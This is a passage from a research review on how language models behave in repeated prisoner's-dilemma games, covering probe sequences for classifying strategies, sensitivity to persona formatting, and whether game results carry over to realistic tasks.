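| Program | C | D | C | D | D | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D | D | C | C |
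| Forgiver | C | C | D | C | D | C | C | C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D |

Tit-for-tat and Forgiver differ only in round 6, and win-stay-lose-shift and grim trigger differ only in round 5. One inconsistent answer could therefore lead to the wrong label, so the researcher would have to repeat the sequence in many separate games. The researcher would still need a program that always cooperates for the endgame question, because a last-round defection against it can't be retaliation.

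### Do token games predict what agents do in real tasks?

To find out whether models behave the same way in token games and real tasks, researchers would have to give the same models both and check whether those that defect in the game also take advantage of others in a task such as negotiating a purchase. Affonso's 38 games don't include such a task. Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing experiment came closer to real work, but they didn't compare it with the same models' play in a token game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun say they don't claim that play in their games carries over to unstructured social interaction.

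Ye and colleagues provide a limited test of whether one property, sensitivity to persona format, carries over to a richer setting. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they simulated a social network in which 100 users discuss AI regulation for 15 rounds. In both settings they compared a persona in prose with one in a list. The network measure is the share of replies and reposts that went to users with a different opinion, and the table gives the size of each change in percentage points:

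| Model | Cooperation with a copy | Replies and reposts across opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.7 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek (V3.2 in the game, V4 Flash in the network) | 1.3 | 7.4 |

Claude reacted most to formatting in the game and least in the network, while DeepSeek did the opposite, although its two results come from different DeepSeek models. So a model's sensitivity to formatting in the game was a poor guide to its sensitivity in the network. The network is still a simulation, and because the test measures only reactions to formatting, it doesn't show whether a model that cooperates in the game would also cooperate when working with others.

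Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared ratings across different games but had too little valid data to show whether skill in one game predicts skill in another. Only four models gave enough usable replies in both the bluffing game and the game about predicting a partner's confidence. The correlation between their ratings in these two games was −0.36, with a plausible range from −0.96 to +0.85. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance one time in twelve.

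A comparison with real tasks would need more models than that. Researchers could instead change how one model plays, for example by giving GPT-5.2 its persona as a list, and see whether it also becomes less cooperative in the real task.
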